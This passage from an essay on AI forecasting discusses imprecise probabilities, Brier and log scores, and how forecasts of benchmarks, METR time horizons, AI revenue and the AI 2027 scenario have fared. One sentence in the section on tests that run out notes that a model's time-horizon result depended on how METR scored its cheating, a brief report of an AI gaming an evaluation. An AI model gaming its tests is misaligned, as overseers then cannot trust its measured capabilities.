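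The usual remedy is to limit the set of allowed weights. If the agency allows weights on saturation from 5% to 40%, and keeps the other curves in their original proportions, the chance ranges from 53% to 85%. Minimising the worst expected loss and minimising the greatest regret now both favour preparing. The unanimity rule still gives no answer, because the break-even chance of two thirds lies inside the range. If the preventable loss were $30 million, preparing would be worthwhile at any chance above one third, and therefore under every weighting in the set.

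New evidence can also narrow a bounded set. If the agency applies the same illustrative update for Claude Mythos Preview, the range shrinks to between 79% and 88%, and the unanimity rule favours preparing even for the $15 million loss. But someone has to choose the bounds, and 5% and 40% are no easier to justify than 20%.

In a 2010 paper, the philosopher Adam Elga objected to imprecise probabilities of any kind. Two bets, offered one after the other, illustrate the problem. One pays $15 if the horizon reaches a month by the deadline and loses $10 if it doesn't, and the other does the reverse. Together they guarantee a profit of $5. Someone whose probability ranges from zero to 99% will refuse both if she accepts a bet only when its expected profit is positive at every probability in that range. A defender of imprecise probabilities can answer that she should consider the two bets together,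 but then she needs a rule for planning ahead as well as one for each choice.

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat AGI forecasts as scenarios, just as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. They recommend adaptable plans that governments reassess when certain things happen, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own. This is good advice when preparations are cheap or useful in many futures. When they are expensive, planners have to decide which scenarios to fund, and judging whether one is plausible enough involves roughly estimating its probability.

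A single prior can therefore still be useful if the forecaster presents it as a judgement. She could report 71% and say that it assumes a 20% chance of a ceiling low enough to prevent a one-month horizon by the end of 2028. A reader who puts that chance at 50% can then multiply 0.89 by 0.5 and get 45%.

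## How the forecasts have fared

Whether or not a one-month time horizon arrives by the end of 2028, the outcome would not show that 71% was the wrong probability for it. A record of many forecasts can give better evidence of how accurate forecasters' probabilities are. AI forecasters have been building such a record for years, although it contains fewer independent results than questions.

### Scoring a probability

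A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Her 80% intervals should contain the true value about 80% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make her forecasts useful. Someone who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but she can't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

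The Brier score also takes account of how well forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't. For a yes-or-no question, it is

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The log score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened. Zero is again perfect, but if something happens that she called impossible, her score is minus infinity.

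Under both rules, a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes the chance is q but reports p, her expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on her report, and it is zero when p equals q.

Brier and log scores treat surprises differently. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. Experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, both close to the worst possible. Their log scores are −3.8 and −2.5. That gap of 1.3 means the experts gave the result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters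 did, the ratio someone would use in Bayes' rule to decide which group to trust more.

It's hard to tell skill from luck reliably with only a few questions. Suppose several independent events each have a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster says 70% every time, and an overconfident one says 90%. On five questions, the first forecaster gets the better Brier score only 47% of the time, ties 36% of the time, and loses 17% of the time. Her chance of getting the better score rises to 62% on ten questions and 98% on a hundred.

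AI forecasts often come in very small sets. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people that asked, among other things, whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings during 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three, so the medians had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. If OpenAI had not raised the third rating, the score would have been 0.12.

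Larger contests can be inconclusive too. In summer 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus matched ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), but if the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

### One surprise, several wrong forecasts

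In August 2021 the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt started a contest to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks. He recruited professional forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. A year later, Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared their first predictions with the results:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
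|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool a model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell far into the upper tails of the forecasters' distributions. On MATH, one model, Minerva, raised the record from 7% to 50%, and its results were published on the forecasts' target date. Had they been published a day later, the record on that date would still have been 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

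Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU but doesn't explain the miss on MATH. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 90% chance that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for an unrestricted forecast of MATH scores in 2026. Minerva's score was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast four years early.

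The Hypermind crowd, Lifland and Samotsvety all forecast too low, but their errors are close to a single observation because they all failed to foresee the same jump.

The next year went better. Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Metaculus did slightly better, while Hypermind's forecasters again greatly underestimated the MMLU score. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) warns that two results are very few, so he also checked his published reasoning. He had named most of the improvements that raised the MATH score, but had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. Checking the reasoning lets a forecaster learn several things from each outcome.

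### Experts, superforecasters and bullish volunteers

The 2022 tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions, of which 38 now have known outcomes. Those 38 include questions on four AI benchmarks: MATH, MMLU, a reading test called QuALITY, and the Olympiad. On average, the experts had assigned a probability of 24.6% to the actual outcomes on these four benchmarks, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

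The superforecasters and experts weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups' forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air were more than 30 times the actual amount.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat the rule. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly or events that rarely happen, so this result supports extrapolation less than it might seem to.

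The 421 people in the 2025 survey were an unusual group. They mostly came through social media and a newsletter about AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Here is how they did:

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
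| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73.0% |

The average of the last column is 77%, close to the ideal 80%. The roughly 900 intervals covered only seven outcomes, so this is weak evidence that such people are calibrated.

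The near-perfect median forecast on FrontierMath was also partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, up from a previous record of 2%. The median of forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median of those made afterward was about 10% too high.

Ajeya Cotra, the author of the biological anchors report, came third. She overestimated the results on nearly every benchmark and predicted revenue of about $17 billion. Benchmark progress that year wasn't much faster than this group expected, and the group's largest error was on revenue.

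### Forecasts for the end of 2026

In January 2026, Cotra published new forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The record at the time was just under five hours.

METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it (*Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026). She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, but she noted that the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, with ten months of progress still to come. Her January forecast had implied only about a 1% chance of a horizon over 100 hours, assuming its upper half followed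 a lognormal curve.

Cotra's revision may turn out to be worse than the forecast it replaced. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that METR's November update puts the best models at about a working week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. Forty hours would match Cotra's 80th percentile from January, and reaching 100 hours would take nearly five more months at that pace. But this is a second-hand account of results on a new set of tasks, so it can't show whether a forecast about the old set was right.

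METR's staff were also cautious. In an informal poll in late 2025, when the longest time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, about a dozen of them put the chance of it exceeding 16 hours by the end of 2026 at 68% on average, and the chance of it exceeding 32 hours at 29%. In May, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

The clearest underestimate came from a much larger panel. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results, at 3 hours 6 minutes.

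The experts' median forecast implied a doubling time of about seven months, which was METR's original estimate for the years since 2019. A doubling time of four months would have implied a forecast of more than six hours. The median expert also gave even odds that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months from Claude Mythos Preview's level, it would reach eight hours in early 2027, so that forecast requires a sharp slowdown.

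A median forecast hides a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The writer Benjamin Todd joined this panel in August 2025 and later graded his own forecasts. He had predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most panelists. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year early. His forecast of six hours for the 80% time horizon still looked reasonable in October. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) blames his misses largely on not knowing whether the faster progress since 2024 would last.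 He often forecast a number midway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued.

Many of the panel's forecasts may have been too low for the same reason. If so, the misses on mathematics, programming and time horizons mostly reflect one mistake about the trend, and counting them separately exaggerates the evidence that experts always underestimate progress.

In January, Cotra also forecast the top score on Epoch's Capabilities Index at the end of the year, with a median of 169. The best model had reached 162.5 by June, and at the recent pace the top score would be about 170 by the end of the year. She also listed ten concrete tasks, giving AI an 80% chance of managing each of the first five during the year and a 20% chance for each of the rest. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she judged in August that AI had clearly managed two of the easier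 five, finishing a Pokémon game and getting a perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad. Planning a wedding was still far off. She thought AI was reaching such milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted, but noted that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

### Was *AI 2027* too fast?

The AI Futures Project grades its dated scenario, *AI 2027*, by comparing the pace of events with the pace it predicted. Early in 2026, the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. Scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen only 2.5 points by the middle of 2025, compared with the 13 points predicted. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

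The figure depends on how one averages. The authors averaged over categories and got between 58 and 66%. Averaging their 15 predictions individually gives 75%, but seven of those concern computation, so this counts closely related results several times. The time-horizon grade also depends on the baseline. Progress was at 66% of the pace in the graph published with the scenario, but that graph contained an error. Compared with a central run of the underlying model, progress was at 104% of the predicted pace.

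At 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computation and staff to slow, so they moved the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Events have since moved closer to the scenario. In October, Todd put the pace at 70 to 90%, citing a later update from the same team. The scenario had AI speeding up AI research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. The early grading found the speedup behind schedule, but METR estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calls that several months ahead of *AI 2027*. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor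 of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's figure covers only one company, though, and Naam calculates from data on real work that the scenario overestimates the length of tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100.

*AI 2027* also wasn't a median forecast when it came out. Lifland explains on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Todd describes the published version as a modal forecast, meaning the most likely course of events. When events can run late by much more than they can run early, the median date is later than the most likely one, so a good modal forecast will usually turn out too early.

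Other broad forecasts have a mixed record. Todd finds that leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. The State of AI Report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 yearly predictions from 2018 to 2025. The predictions came without probabilities, so nobody can tell whether this 48% hit rate is good. On Metaculus, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and 2026, while AI was beating most forecasts of its test scores. That question requires a single system to pass several different tests, so rapid progress on most of them needn't bring the date closer.

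Forecasts of benchmark scores have therefore mostly been too low, while some forecasts of broader change have been too fast. The Wharton curve and Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress were also too low. Different people made the two kinds of forecast, so these errors don't establish that AI improves faster on tests than forecasters expect and changes the world more slowly. The superforecasters who underestimated test scores had modest expectations of AI in general, while *AI 2027* predicted a great deal of progress. The 2025 survey asked optimists about both, and their forecasts were about right for test scores but far too low for revenue. Revenue has also exceeded the forecast in *AI 2027*, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic's annual rate at that time was around $65 billion.

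Accuracy on short-term questions hasn't helped identify whose long-term views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 predicted benchmarks slightly better than those who expected them sooner, but the difference was well within what chance could produce.

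### Tests that run out before the forecast is due

Some forecasts never get a clear result. Of the 111 questions about AI that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023, though some of the others weren't yet due (Open Philanthropy, 2023). In the 2025 survey, the question about AI persuasion lapsed because OpenAI dropped that category from its risk framework. OSWorld's makers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the forecasts and the result refer to partly different tests.

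The most common problem with measuring time horizons is that models become too capable for the test. For most of 2026, METR's tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours, a figure near the bottom of Cotra's January forecast range. The tasks could have shown that her forecast was too high, but not whether 24 hours was more accurate than 100. METR's staff had expected this problem and gave only about a 60% chance that their poll question would have a clear answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's result was below Cotra's range or far above it, depending on how METR scored cheating. METR also warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models, and lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models without a time horizon.

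Leaving out forecasts whose tests became too easy to measure further progress would bias the record. A test is most likely to become too easy when AI improves faster than its designers expected, so the omitted forecasts would tend to be those that most underestimated progress.

One partial solution is to score the probability a forecaster gave to "at least 16 hours". Cotra's January forecast gave it roughly 77%, and METR's staff gave it 68%. But a forecaster who was certain of 10,000 hours would get a perfect score. Harder tests such as METR's November suite are better, but they can only score forecasts made about them.

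Validation can also delay a result for years. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, but Todd notes that formal validation could take several years.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panelists whether most of them will someday agree that AGI exists, which avoids the need for a test of AGI. The median expert gives this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it happens, a 25% chance of happening by 2039. The question can be resolved even if every benchmark becomes useless, but panelists have to forecast one another's opinions as well as AI progress.

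Forecasts are easy to misreport when a question asks panelists to predict a later judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report after critics found an error involving such a question, according to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. *A major flaw* raises a separate objection to a question about progress by 2030. The question offered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios but no "none of these" option, so a panelist who expected something else had to choose one of the three.
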